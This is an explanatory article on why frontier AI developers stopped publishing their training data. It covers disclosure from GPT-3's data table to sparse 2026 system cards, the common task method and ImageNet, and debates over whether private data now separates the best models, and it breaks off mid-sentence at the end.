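# Closed training data in frontier AI models, and why it has replaced open benchmark datasets as a source of progress

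## What training data is and how it stopped being published

Training data is the material a machine-learning model learns from. It can be text, computer code, images, audio, video, or records of people carrying out a task. All the data used to train a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, is called the *training corpus*, and a corpus today runs to trillions of words. During the 2010s most researchers used datasets that anyone could download, and named them in their papers. The companies with the strongest models of 2026, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, collect, filter, buy or generate much of their own data. They publish neither the data nor a description detailed enough for anyone else to rebuild it. People in the field disagree about whether this private data is why those models are ahead, and whether the companies have good reason to keep it private.

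### Tokens and training compute

Before a language model can learn from text, a program called a tokenizer cuts the text into *tokens*, which are short strings of characters ranging from one letter to a whole common word. Many developers build the tokenizer by byte-pair encoding, which starts with single characters or bytes and repeatedly merges the most frequent adjacent pair into a new token until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023), a report on a family of models from Meta, describes a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. English text has roughly four tokens for every three words, so a trillion tokens is about 750 billion words.

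Training compute is the amount of arithmetic that goes into making a model. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation: one addition or multiplication of decimal numbers. A common rule of thumb is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is the compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up the model, also called its weights) and D is the number of tokens the model processes in training. The 6 comes from about two operations per parameter to predict each token and about four more to work out how the parameters should change afterwards.

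*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) describes OpenAI's GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. By the rule, that took 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP. *LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023) describes Meta's largest model of that generation, which has 65 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. By the same rule, that took about 5.5 × 10²³ FLOP, and the run lasted about 21 days on 2,048 graphics processors. Meta's model was well under half the size of GPT-3 but needed more compute because it processed more than four times as many tokens.

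### What a model learns from at each stage

*Pretraining* is the first and largest stage. The model takes in a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training program then adjusts the parameters so that the token that did come next gets a higher probability. For a text of T tokens, the quantity it pushes down (the loss) is

L = −(1/T) Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

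where xₜ is the token at position t. Nobody has to label anything, since the text supplies its own answers, and so developers can use web pages by the billion. The pretraining data in Google's *Gemini 2.5 Flash* model card consists of public web documents, code, images, audio and video.

*Mid-training* continues the same process on a smaller, more selective dataset with a large share of material such as mathematics and code. Developers set its boundaries differently, and some count it as the last part of pretraining.

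*Post-training* turns a text predictor into an assistant that follows instructions, and it needs quite different material. For the chat version of Llama 2, Touvron and colleagues began with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from example requests paired with good responses. Next, human raters compared alternative responses, and the team used these comparisons to train a separate *reward model* to predict which response a person would prefer. The chat model then learned to produce responses that the reward model scored highly. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Meta's team kept collecting comparisons as the chat model improved, because a reward model trained only on old responses scores new ones inaccurately.

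More recent post-training also uses tasks whose answers a program can check. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* mentions reinforcement learning with data for multi-step reasoning, problem-solving and theorem-proving. For tasks that involve acting as well as answering, developers build an *RL environment*, which is a simulated workplace, such as a code repository or a copy of a website, with tasks and a grader. At any stage, some of the material may be *synthetic data*, which another model wrote or rewrote. A *training-data asset* is any data of these kinds that a developer owns or controls and trains on, from a filtered web corpus to a set of graded tasks.

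### Benchmarks and their splits

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of problems with a scoring rule, which lets people compare models. Many benchmarks come already divided into a *training split*, which a model may learn from, and a *test split*, which is used only for scoring so that a high score reflects some general skill rather than memorization. Often there is also a development split, which researchers use to try out settings before the final test.

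GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, shows how the division works with large language models. OpenAI included part of the GSM8K training split in GPT-4's pretraining mix, disclosed this in a footnote, and reported a score of 92.0% on the benchmark. Training on that data is an ordinary use of a training split, but it makes the score hard to compare with that of a model that never saw such problems.

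*Contamination* occurs when test problems, or close copies of them, end up in the training data. This happens easily when the corpus comes from the web, because people post test problems online. For GPT-3, Brown and colleagues searched the corpus for overlaps with their benchmarks and tried to delete them. A bug left some in place, and retraining would have cost too much, so they estimated the effect on each score instead. OpenAI found that parts of the BIG-bench benchmark had accidentally ended up in GPT-4's training set, so it left BIG-bench out of the results.

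### Closed, open-weight and fully open

Developers release models to different degrees, and the word "open" on its own hides the difference that matters here.

| | Public can use the model | Weights to download | Training data | Training code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed (GPT-4, Claude) | Usually, through an app or paid interface | No | No | No |
| Open-weight (Llama 2) | Yes | Yes | No | Usually not |
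| Fully open (OLMo) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Anyone with suitable hardware can run and modify an open-weight model, but they cannot inspect its training data. OLMo, from the Allen Institute for AI, is fully open. *Dolma* (2024) describes the institute's three-trillion-token training corpus, which anyone can download.

A developer can describe a corpus without releasing it. OpenAI never released GPT-3's corpus or weights, but it disclosed a fair amount about what the corpus contained. Most of what changed after 2020 was in this kind of description.

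### From a table to a phrase, 2020 to 2023

In May 2020, Brown and colleagues published a table of GPT-3's training data, with the figures below. An epoch is one full pass through a dataset.

| Dataset | Share of training mix | Size in tokens | Epochs in the whole run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl, after filtering | 60% | 410 billion | 0.44 |
| WebText2 | 22% | 19 billion | 2.9 |
| Books1 | 8% | 12 billion | 1.9 |
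| Books2 | 8% | 55 billion | 0.43 |
| Wikipedia | 3% | 3 billion | 3.4 |

The shares add up to 101% because of rounding. They are deliberately not proportional to the sizes of the datasets, because OpenAI drew more often on the sources it considered better. Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, supplied 60% of the 300 billion training tokens, or 180 billion, which was less than half of that dataset. Wikipedia was used more than three times over. According to the text around the table, the Common Crawl portion came from 41 monthly snapshots, and filtering cut it from 45 terabytes of compressed text to 570 gigabytes.

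An outsider could have rebuilt some of this data. WebText2 consists of pages that Reddit users had linked to, and *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) states that each link needed at least three "karma", Reddit's count of net approval. But OpenAI described the two book collections as "internet-based books corpora" and had still not released them when *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) appeared.

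Other large developers followed the same custom for a while. In *Scaling Language Models* (2021), DeepMind reported trying seven mixtures for its model Gopher and published the one it chose: half web pages from its own scrape, 30% books, 10% news and 10% C4 (a cleaned version of Common Crawl), with each share reduced slightly to make room for Wikipedia and code. *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (2022), which describes a model from Microsoft and NVIDIA, includes a data table with the same columns as GPT-3's. But practice was uneven. In early 2023, Meta's LLaMA team complained that most existing models relied on data that was private or undocumented, and gave as an example data labeled only "Books – 2TB".

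Their own paper, from February 2023, is the high point of disclosure by a leading company. Touvron and colleagues restricted themselves to publicly available data and listed seven sources:

- Common Crawl, 67%
- C4, 15%
- code from GitHub, 4.5%
- Wikipedia, 4.5%
- books, 4.5%
- research papers from arXiv, 2.5%
- the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, 2%

Meta gave the size on disk, the number of epochs and the main cleaning steps for each source. It kept only code projects under three named licenses and only the 28 largest Stack Exchange sites. "Publicly available" did not mean that rights holders had agreed. Part of the book data was Books3, which according to *The Pile* (2021) came from a copy of the contents of Bibliotik, a private file-sharing site. The recipe was also incomplete, because, as *Dolma* points out, Meta did not report the threshold at which its quality filter discarded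 a page. Still, a competent team could have built a close approximation of this corpus from the paper alone.

OpenAI broke with the custom the following month in its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), which describes the pretraining data only as a combination of public material, for example from the internet, and material that OpenAI had licensed from others. The report gives no sizes, shares or source names for the corpus as a whole. OpenAI cited competition and safety as its reasons for withholding how it had built the dataset, along with the model's size, hardware, training compute and training method. It said it planned to share further technical details with outside parties who could advise it on weighing those concerns against the scientific value of openness.

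Meta's change in July 2023 is in some ways more telling, because Meta was still giving its models away. The Llama 2 corpus had grown to two trillion tokens, and Touvron and colleagues described it as "a new mix of data from publicly available sources." They added that it held no data from Meta's products and that they had removed some sites with a lot of personal information. They also said they had drawn more heavily on the most factual sources, but they named none of those sources. A table in the report compares the training data of the two generations of models, with a reference to the LLaMA paper for the first and a single phrase for the second. The report still includes the learning rates, the number of processor-hours and an estimate of the carbon emissions.

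Later open-weight releases mostly stayed at this level of disclosure. An appendix to *Understanding Subword Compositionality of Large Language Models* (2025) collects what several developers had disclosed. For Llama 3, Meta gave rough shares by type of content: 50% general knowledge, 25% mathematics and reasoning, 17% code and 8% multilingual text. Readers can learn from these shares what kinds of text Meta used, but not where it came from. Google reported 8 trillion tokens of pretraining data for its 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, and Alibaba reported 18 trillion for Qwen2.5, but neither gave proportions. Some smaller developers disclosed more. Stability AI published its complete list of datasets and sampling shares in *Stable LM 2 1.6B Technical Report* (2024), and remarked that reports on comparable models often left out such details.

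### The system cards of late 2026

Developers of closed models now release each model with a *system card* or *model card*, a document mainly about safety tests and capabilities. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) describes the makeup of the training data in one 23-word sentence, in which OpenAI states that it used "diverse datasets" and filtered them, in part to reduce personal information. The next paragraph covers reinforcement learning but does not describe the tasks or where they came from.

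Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, from the same week, is more than 200 pages long and covers training data in one seven-sentence paragraph. Anthropic describes the data as a "proprietary mix" of public information from the internet, public and private datasets, and synthetic data from other models. Four of the sentences are about the company's web crawler and how website owners can block it. Anthropic announced the next version on November 9 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Mowshowitz read the new system card closely in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) and found no meaningful differences between its training summary and earlier ones.

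Google describes a new model's training data by referring to an earlier model. The "Training Dataset" entry in the model card for Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) consists only of a statement that the model is based on Gemini 3.6 Flash. The card for the earlier Gemini 3 Pro lists categories of data (public datasets, crawled pages, licensed data, user data, material from Google's own business and staff, and synthetic data) but no amounts. Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report*, part of an index of developers' openness, gives Google a score of zero for disclosing which of its products supplied the most user data.

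By comparison, the GPT-3 paper had four paragraphs on its training data, an appendix on filtering, and a table of fifteen numbers. The passages on the makeup of the data in the Astra and Fable 5.1 cards contain no numbers. OpenAI says more about Astra in a seven-page form for the European Union, *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), which puts the text at "more than 10 trillion tokens", the highest of three ranges on the form. OpenAI also reports using conversations from ChatGPT, synthetic data from three of its earlier models, and examples of office work written for it by experienced professionals. It names only one dataset, Common Crawl, and omits the token count and share of the mix that it published for Common Crawl in 2020.

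## The case that shared datasets drove progress in the 2010s

Many researchers believe that shared data made machine learning advance so quickly before the leading developers stopped sharing their training data. The best-known versions of this view come from Mark Liberman, a linguist at the University of Pennsylvania, David Donoho, a statistician at Stanford, and Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems in Tübingen. All three give much of the credit to how the field organized its competitions, though they differ in emphasis.

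### The common task method

Liberman (2015), in *Why Human Language Technology (almost) works*, traces the arrangement to a funding crisis. In 1966 a committee under John Pierce, an executive at Bell Labs, reported that machine translation was not very good, and US funders stopped paying for it. Three years later Pierce wrote that most people working on speech recognition behaved like "mad inventors or untrustworthy engineers". DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, tried a speech program from 1972 to 1975 and judged it a failure. In 1985 Charles Wayne, who was on loan to DARPA from the National Security Agency, designed a new program that would protect funders from being fooled again. It had three parts:

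- **Public training data.** Every team got the same training and development data at the start.
- **A common score.** The organizers published a detailed task definition and the scoring software before anyone began.
- **Hidden test answers and an impartial referee.** The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government body with no entry of its own, held back the final test data and ran the evaluations.

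Teams also had to explain their methods to the sponsor and to each other when the results came out. Liberman calls this arrangement the *common task method*. Funders liked it because they could see whether error rates were falling. Researchers complained at first about being tested twice a year, but the scoring software was public, and they were soon using it to test themselves every hour. Groups without DARPA money joined too. In Liberman's account, error rates on a typical task then fell by a fixed percentage each year, mostly through many small improvements.

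Liberman compares two conferences to show how far the method spread. None of the 34 presentations at a 1983 meeting on applied language processing used a published dataset or a formal metric, while all 274 at the field's main conference in 2010 used published data and published evaluation methods. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) describes the same change across machine learning, where beating the best known score became the usual way to justify a new algorithm. Liberman's comparison shows that researchers adopted the method, but not that the method caused the progress. Liberman also has an interest in the argument, because he is the longtime director of the Linguistic Data Consortium, which distributes such datasets.

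Donoho (2023), in *Data Science at the Singularity*, argues that shared code matters alongside shared data and contests. He thinks progress speeds up sharply when researchers can download the data, rerun someone else's program and compare scores, all within minutes. He calls this *frictionless reproducibility* and describes what happens when one of the three ingredients is missing. Without a contest, nobody has a defined task to compete on. Without shared code, as in Netflix's million-dollar prize for predicting film ratings, teams cannot build on each other's work. Without common data, as he finds in some clinical research on private patient records, researchers cannot reproduce the results at all.

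Donoho's boldest claim is that if deep learning had not taken off in 2012, the same research habits would still have produced striking improvements with some other technique. He points out that later researchers matched the 2012 breakthrough with a quite different design. That makes the claim plausible, but it cannot be tested directly.

### How ImageNet worked

The most famous shared dataset of the decade is ImageNet, a collection of labeled photographs first published in 2009. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) explains how the team built it. The team took the categories from WordNet, a database that arranges English nouns in a hierarchy of concepts. For each concept, they searched several image search engines using all the synonyms, then repeated the searches in Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian.

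Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, looked at each image and voted on whether it belonged in its ImageNet category. People agree more readily on whether an image shows a cat than on whether it shows a Burmese cat, so some categories needed more votes than others. At least ten workers voted on a first sample of images for each category, and the team used those votes to set how much agreement the remaining images needed. By August 2014, ImageNet held 14,197,122 images in 21,841 categories.

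The annual contest, which began in 2010, used 1,000 of those categories, and from 2012 on, 120 of them were dog breeds. Each team got about 1.2 million labeled training images, 50,000 labeled images for tuning, and at least 100,000 unlabeled test images. The organizers collected the test images separately for the contest, so none had appeared in the published dataset. Teams uploaded their predictions to a server and learned their scores at the end. From 2010 to 2013, the rules allowed training only on the data provided. In 2014 the organizers added a separate track for entries that used outside data.

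Each photo had a single label even if it showed several things. A picture labeled "strawberry" might also contain an apple, and a program had no way to know which one the label named. The organizers therefore allowed five guesses per image. The *top-5 error* is

error = (1/N) Σᵢ minⱼ dᵢⱼ

where N is the number of test images and dᵢⱼ is 0 if guess j for image i matches the label and 1 if it does not. In other words, it is the share of images for which all five guesses were wrong.

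| Year | Winner | Top-5 error |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC and University of Illinois | 28.2% |
| 2011 | Xerox Research Centre Europe | 25.8% |
| 2012 | SuperVision (AlexNet), University of Toronto | 16.4% |
| 2013 | Clarifai | 11.7% |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet, Google | 6.7% |
| 2015 | ResNet, Microsoft | 3.57% |
| 2016 | Trimps-Soushen | 2.99% |
| 2017 | SENet | 2.25% |

The figures up to 2014 are for entries that used only the provided data. Those for 2015 and 2017 appear in *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), a textbook that dates the end of the classification contest to 2017. The textbook also gives human error as about 5%, which makes ResNet the first winner to do better than people. The evidence for that figure is thin, because Russakovsky and colleagues tested only two people. One practiced on 500 images and then got 5.1% wrong, and the other practiced on 100 and got 12.0% wrong.

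### What fixing the data made visible

The runner-up in 2012, a team from the University of Tokyo, had an error of 26.2%, almost ten points behind Toronto. The next three teams had 27.0%, 27.1% and 29.6%. All four used hand-designed features, while the Toronto team trained a large neural network directly on the pixels.

Every team had the same images, so the gap had to come from the method, the computing power behind it, or the care taken in tuning it. If Toronto had used its own photographs, nobody could have told whether the network or the photographs accounted for the gap. Chance was not a serious possibility, because the standard error of a 16.4% error rate on 100,000 images is √(0.164 × 0.836 / 100,000), or about 0.12 percentage points.

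Toronto also submitted a version trained on extra images from a larger ImageNet release, which scored 15.3%. The additional data improved the result by about one point, while the best and second-best methods that year were ten points apart. In 2013 the contest attracted 24 teams, compared with 21 in the previous three years combined, and the vast majority followed Toronto in using deep convolutional networks.

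This is good evidence that a shared dataset helps a field recognize a better method and switch to it quickly, but weaker evidence that the contest produced the method. The survey *Academic competitions* (2023) credits ImageNet as a catalyst and test bed for deep learning in computer vision, but says the challenge did not itself produce the inventions.

ImageNet gave researchers a common test and far more labeled pictures than they had before. Russakovsky and colleagues partly credit the amount of training data, together with graphics processors, for making it possible to learn directly from pixels. The common test worked only because everyone had the same images, but a private dataset of the same size could have supplied the pictures just as well, at least to its owner.

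### Dividing the gains between algorithms and compute

Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, tried to measure where the ImageNet gains came from. They fitted a statistical model to the results of more than a hundred published image classifiers. It predicts top-1 accuracy (the share of images for which the first guess is right) as

P = σ(C) × σ(D)

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. C rises with the logarithm of training compute and D with the logarithm of the number of training images. Both can also rise with the calendar year, and that part is what counts as algorithmic progress: anything that improved over time when compute and images stayed the same.

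Because the two terms multiply, the credit each factor gets depends on the order in which the factors are added. Erdil and Besiroglu averaged each factor's credit over all six possible orders, which gives its Shapley value. Some of their results are below.

| Improvement | Algorithms | Compute | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet to ResNet-50 | 64.9% | 35.1% | none |
| AlexNet to ResNeXt-101 | 70.6% | 29.3% | none |
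| AlexNet to BiT-L | 40.8% | 47.2% | 12.1% |
| AlexNet to ViT-e | 41.6% | 43.6% | 14.8% |
| ResNeXt-101 to ViT-e | 30.3% | 41.6% | 28.1% |

Epoch AI, the research group behind the work, attributes roughly 45% of the progress to compute, 45% to algorithms and 10% to data. The estimates are imprecise. In the same model, better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given accuracy every nine months, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 4 to 25 months.

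The large share for algorithms gives some support to the case for shared datasets, since a common test is supposed to encourage better algorithms. The small share for data is much less informative. AlexNet, ResNet-50 and ResNeXt-101 were all trained on the same 1.28 million images, so data could not have contributed to the improvements in the first two rows. Once developers used more images, data accounted for up to 28% of the improvement.

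Russakovsky and colleagues made a more direct comparison, because between 2013 and 2014 the organizers enlarged the training set for a related contest in which programs had to find and name every object in a picture. A system from the University of Amsterdam rose from 22.6 to 26.3 points out of 100 when its developers retrained it on the larger set and changed nothing else. Their improved method, trained on the same set, reached 32.0. The better method therefore added more (5.7 points) than the extra data did (3.7 points).

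### SQuAD and GLUE

Language researchers built contests on the same pattern. In 2016 a Stanford team released the Stanford Question Answering Dataset (SQuAD), with more than 100,000 questions that crowd workers had written about Wikipedia articles. Each answer is a stretch of text from the article. Stanford published the training and development splits, kept the test split private, and ran competing teams' programs on it. GLUE (General Language Understanding Evaluation) followed in 2018. It averages scores on nine tasks, such as deciding whether one sentence implies another, and its organizers also kept test labels private.

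Systems passed the human scores on both benchmarks in less than two years, and then did the same on the harder versions that replaced them.

| Benchmark | Released | Human score | First system above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 1.1 | June 2016 | 82.3% exact answers | January 2018 |
| GLUE | April 2018 | 87.1 | June 2019 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | June 2018 | 86.8% exact answers | March 2019 |
| SuperGLUE | May 2019 | 89.8 | January 2021 |

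SQuAD 2.0 added more than 50,000 questions that the article does not answer, so a program also had to detect when there was no answer to give. SuperGLUE is a harder set of tasks from some of GLUE's creators. As with ImageNet, a score above the human score means only that a system did better than the particular people who took the test.

Unlike entrants in the early ImageNet contests, teams competing on GLUE could pretrain on any text they liked. Google's BERT, which raised the best GLUE score to 80.5 in October 2018, had first learned from Wikipedia and thousands of books. In 2019 researchers at Facebook trained a BERT-style model, RoBERTa, for longer and on about ten times as much text, and it matched or beat the newer methods that had overtaken BERT. Some of the gains credited to better methods had evidently come from more data and longer training. Readers could still use the scores to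 find the best system but could no longer tell why it was best, and this problem got worse once developers began training on most of the web.

### Did the rankings mean anything?

Statistics textbooks recommend using a test set once. If researchers repeatedly change a model and keep whichever version scores best on the test, their choices gradually fit the quirks of those questions. Hiding the answers slows this down but does not stop it. In 2015 the ImageNet organizers barred Baidu for a year because its team had used about 30 accounts to test its models some 200 times in six months, when the limit was two submissions a week. Outside the contest, most papers reported scores on the 50,000 validation images, whose labels were public.

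In 2019 researchers at Berkeley checked how much years of tuning models to the same test sets had distorted results. They built new test sets for ImageNet and for CIFAR-10, a dataset of tiny images in ten categories, following the original procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10, but the models stayed in nearly the same order. Improvements on the old tests also corresponded to larger improvements on the new ones, the opposite of what one would expect if the models had only been fitted to the old tests. The researchers concluded that accuracy fell because the new images were slightly harder.

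Salaudeen and Hardt (2024), in *ImageNot*, built a dataset that matched ImageNet in size but was otherwise as different as they could make it. When they trained the main network designs of the ImageNet years on it from scratch, the designs ranked in the same order as they had on ImageNet. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets* reports 2,916 label errors among the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, or about 6%, and finds that correcting or removing them also leaves the rankings unchanged.

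In the essay *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Hardt concludes that rankings are the main scientific product of benchmarks. A model's 76% accuracy on ImageNet is a poor guide to how often it will be right on other photographs, but the better of two models on ImageNet will usually be better elsewhere too. If that is right, researchers who spent the decade pursuing small improvements on one dataset were learning something general about which designs work. The evidence comes mostly from image classification, using models all trained on about a million images.

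### Who made the datasets, and who had more

Anyone could download these datasets, but a small number of institutions made the popular ones. In 2021 Bernard Koch and three colleagues studied which datasets researchers had used between 2015 and 2020. They found that work in most areas was concentrating on fewer datasets over time, though less so in language research. More than half of the uses they counted were of datasets from twelve institutions, a mix of universities and companies. Hardt accepts the related criticism that benchmarks serve industry's goals and give large companies a structural advantage. A few groups therefore had a large say in what the field made progress on, though none of this shows that progress was slower than it looked.

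Google's private image collection is a more serious problem for the view that shared data drove progress. In 2017 Google researchers described JFT-300M, a set of 300 million images that the company has never released. Software had assigned the labels, and about a fifth of them were wrong. Using standard network designs, the researchers varied the amount of data and found that performance on several vision tasks rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of images. One network reached 77.5% top-1 accuracy when trained on the ImageNet contest data alone, and 79.2% when trained on JFT-300M first.

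A later Google project, BiT, gives a cleaner comparison. Its largest network reached 81.3% on ImageNet when trained on the contest's 1.28 million images, 85.4% after pretraining on the full public ImageNet, and 87.5% after pretraining on JFT-300M. Public data therefore added about four points, and data that only Google had added another two. BiT-L is the JFT-300M version, and ViT-e was trained on a larger private successor, so all of the data contribution in Erdil and Besiroglu's comparisons above came from images that outsiders could not get.

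Google's private data also affected which method looked best. In 2020, Google researchers applied the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, to images. Large transformers did worse than BiT's convolutional networks when both were trained only on the contest's images, but did better after pretraining on JFT-300M.

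## The case that private data now separates the best models

JFT-300M, a private image dataset, gave Google an edge of about two percentage points on a public image test. Many people who build or study language models think private data now matters much more and will increasingly decide whose models are best. Their case depends on where recent progress came from, why models are good at some things and poor at others, and who holds the data for the skills developers want next.

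### Better data under another name

Forecasters who study AI progress usually start with training compute, which they can estimate, and call whatever compute fails to explain "algorithmic progress". The phrase suggests better network designs and training methods, but a developer can also get a better model from the same compute by changing its training data. Anson Ho of Epoch AI, in *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), counts both kinds of improvement as software progress and thinks "algorithmic progress" is probably a misnomer. In Erdil and Besiroglu's estimates for image classifiers, for example, the data term measures only the number of images, so any benefit from better-chosen images would have shown up as algorithmic progress.

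Among open-weight language models, Alibaba's Qwen3 (2025) has nearly the same network design as Meta's Llama 2 (2023) but scores far higher, so most of the improvement must have come from something other than the design. Qwen3 was trained on about 36 trillion tokens, compared with two trillion for Llama 2, and its data included much more mathematics, code and question-answering, a good deal of it synthetic. By the 6ND estimate of training compute, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 used about 20 times as much as the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, so this comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from better data and how much from longer training.

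*Pretraining progress is mostly data*, an experiment from Dwarkesh Patel's podcast, separated the effects of data and model design by training small models of old and new designs on old and new data with the same compute. Newer data cut the compute needed to reach a given score 12-fold, while newer designs cut it 3.7-fold. Every dataset in the experiment was public, so the result supports the claim that data matters but doesn't show that private data is better.

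In this argument, "better" data mostly means data closer to the tasks developers care about. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) states its main finding in its title. The researchers first searched the training text for runs of eight to 13 words that also appeared in their main benchmarks, so the models are unlikely to have simply memorized the test questions.

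### Skills that follow the data

Current models are *jagged*, a term that Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, use for systems that perform like experts on many hard tasks but fail at some that most people find simple. Leandro von Werra (2026), in *The Jagged AI Frontier is a Data Frontier*, thinks the unevenness comes from the data: models are strong where somebody has made good data for a skill, and weak elsewhere. He compares three fields:

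- **Coding.** GitHub, the main site for sharing code, has 28 million public repositories. Each year programmers add more than a billion recorded changes and merge 500 million proposed ones. A model can learn from the discussion and the corrections as well as the finished program.
- **Mathematics.** Good material was scarcer, so developers searched the web for university exercises and generated more. Alibaba gathered up to a trillion tokens for its Qwen2.5-Math models.
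- **Science.** Papers report results but leave out most of the failed experiments, measurements and conversations that led to them. Synthetic data is less help here, because checking a scientific claim often takes a real experiment.

The pattern fits, but code also has the advantage that a computer can run a program to test whether it works. Von Werra credits the abundance of data rather than the structure of the problems. We cannot tell from coding alone whether he is right, because it has both advantages.

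He also goes too far in saying that he sees no notable signs of models generalizing to novel tasks. The Decoder reported in May 2026 that an internal OpenAI model had disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture, about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Nobody had found that proof before, so no training corpus contained it.

Patel's essay *The data black hole at the center of AI* treats reinforcement learning as a way of making data: the model attempts a problem many times, a checker picks out the correct attempts, and the model learns from those. The model can therefore learn from solutions that no person wrote, but it must already have some chance of reaching a correct one, and Patel thinks that takes enormous numbers of worked examples from human experts in every field. The attempts also take a great deal of compute, so compute explains some of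 the progress. If every success counts afterwards as evidence of good data, no result could count against the theory. One could instead test the narrower claim that models stay weak at a skill until someone supplies expert examples or graded tasks for it.

Job listings offer some support for the narrower version. Patel points to listings for people to turn old documents into polished Word files and for lawyers to write realistic merger paperwork. He estimates that teaching a model each skill takes at least hundreds of experts. *Large language models are general but not that general*, a letter from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes the same laborious search for data in one niche after another. Developers would have little reason to pay for such specific material if training on the web and code had already taught their models these skills.

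### From public code to private offices

If a model's skills depend on its training data, progress on new skills depends on who holds the relevant data. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects and has worked on the OLMo models, observes in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap* (2026) that the tasks developers concentrate on change every 12 to 18 months. He describes a shift from chat, mathematics and simple code to complex programming, and now to fields such as accounting, law and healthcare. Work in these fields requires more expertise and often specialized software, and much less of it is publicly available than code. In *Open models in perpetual catch-up* (2026), he names coding as the one area where he expects open models to stay close behind, because GitHub is available to everyone.

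Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI developers and at companies that build RL environments for a January 2026 Epoch AI newsletter. They found that mathematics and coding environments came first, but developers' demand was growing quickly for environments for office work, such as filing expense reports and updating customer records.

Will Depue, who has worked at OpenAI, takes the argument furthest in *A Stargate for Data*. He thinks the leading models have been similar because their developers trained them on much the same internet, and he expects the models to diverge as companies collect material that others cannot get. He believes they would already be as good at accounting and legal advice as they are at programming if developers had equivalent data for those fields. He also attributes OpenAI's lead in mathematics and Anthropic's in cybersecurity largely to focused data collection.

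In an April 2026 issue of Interconnects, Lambert guessed instead that a model could learn most cybersecurity skills by becoming extremely good at coding. If so, Anthropic's lead in cybersecurity would owe less to special security data. Neither company has published the data that would show whether he is right.

Lambert also acknowledges that there is very little evidence yet about how models compare in the newer fields. In February he wrote that the leading companies' extra compute, purchased data and user data had given them only "relatively fine margins" over open models. He had expected the gap to widen, but in July he said in *Open models recap*, a podcast with Florian Brand, that it seemed to be narrowing.

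### How the training material came apart from the test

In the 2010s, people usually used the same dataset to train models and to measure their performance. *Datasets*, a textbook chapter by Solon Barocas, Moritz Hardt and Arvind Narayanan, lists both uses among six roles that datasets play in machine learning. In the early ImageNet contests, an entry counted only if its network had learned from the official images, so a company that wanted credit for a better method had to train on public data.

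OpenAI separated training data from benchmark datasets with GPT-2. In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019) suspected that training on single-task datasets kept systems narrow, and doubted that anyone could build enough datasets to cover every task.

Their alternative starts from a simple piece of notation. A system for one task learns p(output | input), the probability of each possible output given the input. A general system has to learn

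p(output | input, task)

because the right output also depends on what the user wants done. All three parts can be written as text. A web page that quotes a French sentence and then gives the English is, in effect, a worked example of translation. To predict the next token on many pages like that, a model has to learn some translation, although nobody has labeled the pages as translation exercises.

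Radford and colleagues trained GPT-2 on WebText, a collection of about eight million web pages, and then tested it on existing benchmarks without further training. On CoQA, which tests how well a system answers questions about a passage in a conversation, GPT-2 scored 55 out of 100. It matched or beat three of the four baseline systems without using any of the benchmark's 127,000 training examples. The team had removed Wikipedia from WebText because many tests drew on Wikipedia and the overlap would have confused the results.

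OpenAI never released WebText, the dataset it used to train GPT-2, and outsiders had to build an imitation, but the company could still report scores on public benchmarks. From then on, a benchmark could test models without also supplying their training data. Ben Recht's *Benchmarking Culture* (2026) follows this change through OpenAI's later models. By GPT-4, the company was promoting its results on standardized exams written for people, which have no training split.

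Comparisons between models became harder to interpret. In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Hardt notes that evaluators no longer know or control what data a model was trained on, so a weaker model can outscore a stronger one because its developer prepared it better for the test. He proposes training every model on the same task-specific examples just before comparing them, which partly restores the common preparation that a shared training split used to provide.

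### Why the material became too valuable to share

Speech recognition went through this change early. The TIMIT dataset, from Charles Wayne's DARPA program, had about five hours of speech from 630 people. Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft later built their products on proprietary recordings, and Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan conclude that no major open benchmark can now support training a competitive system.

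The kind of labor changed as well as the quantity. About 49,000 workers from 167 countries labeled ImageNet, but each judgment took little expertise, and a university team could organize the work through a website. A team that needs hundreds of lawyers or accountants for each skill must pay much more.

Kandpal and Raffel (2025), in *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data*, estimated what it would cost to pay people to write entire training corpora from scratch. They assumed 30 words a minute, with almost no time for thought, and $3.85 an hour, the median minimum wage across 167 countries:

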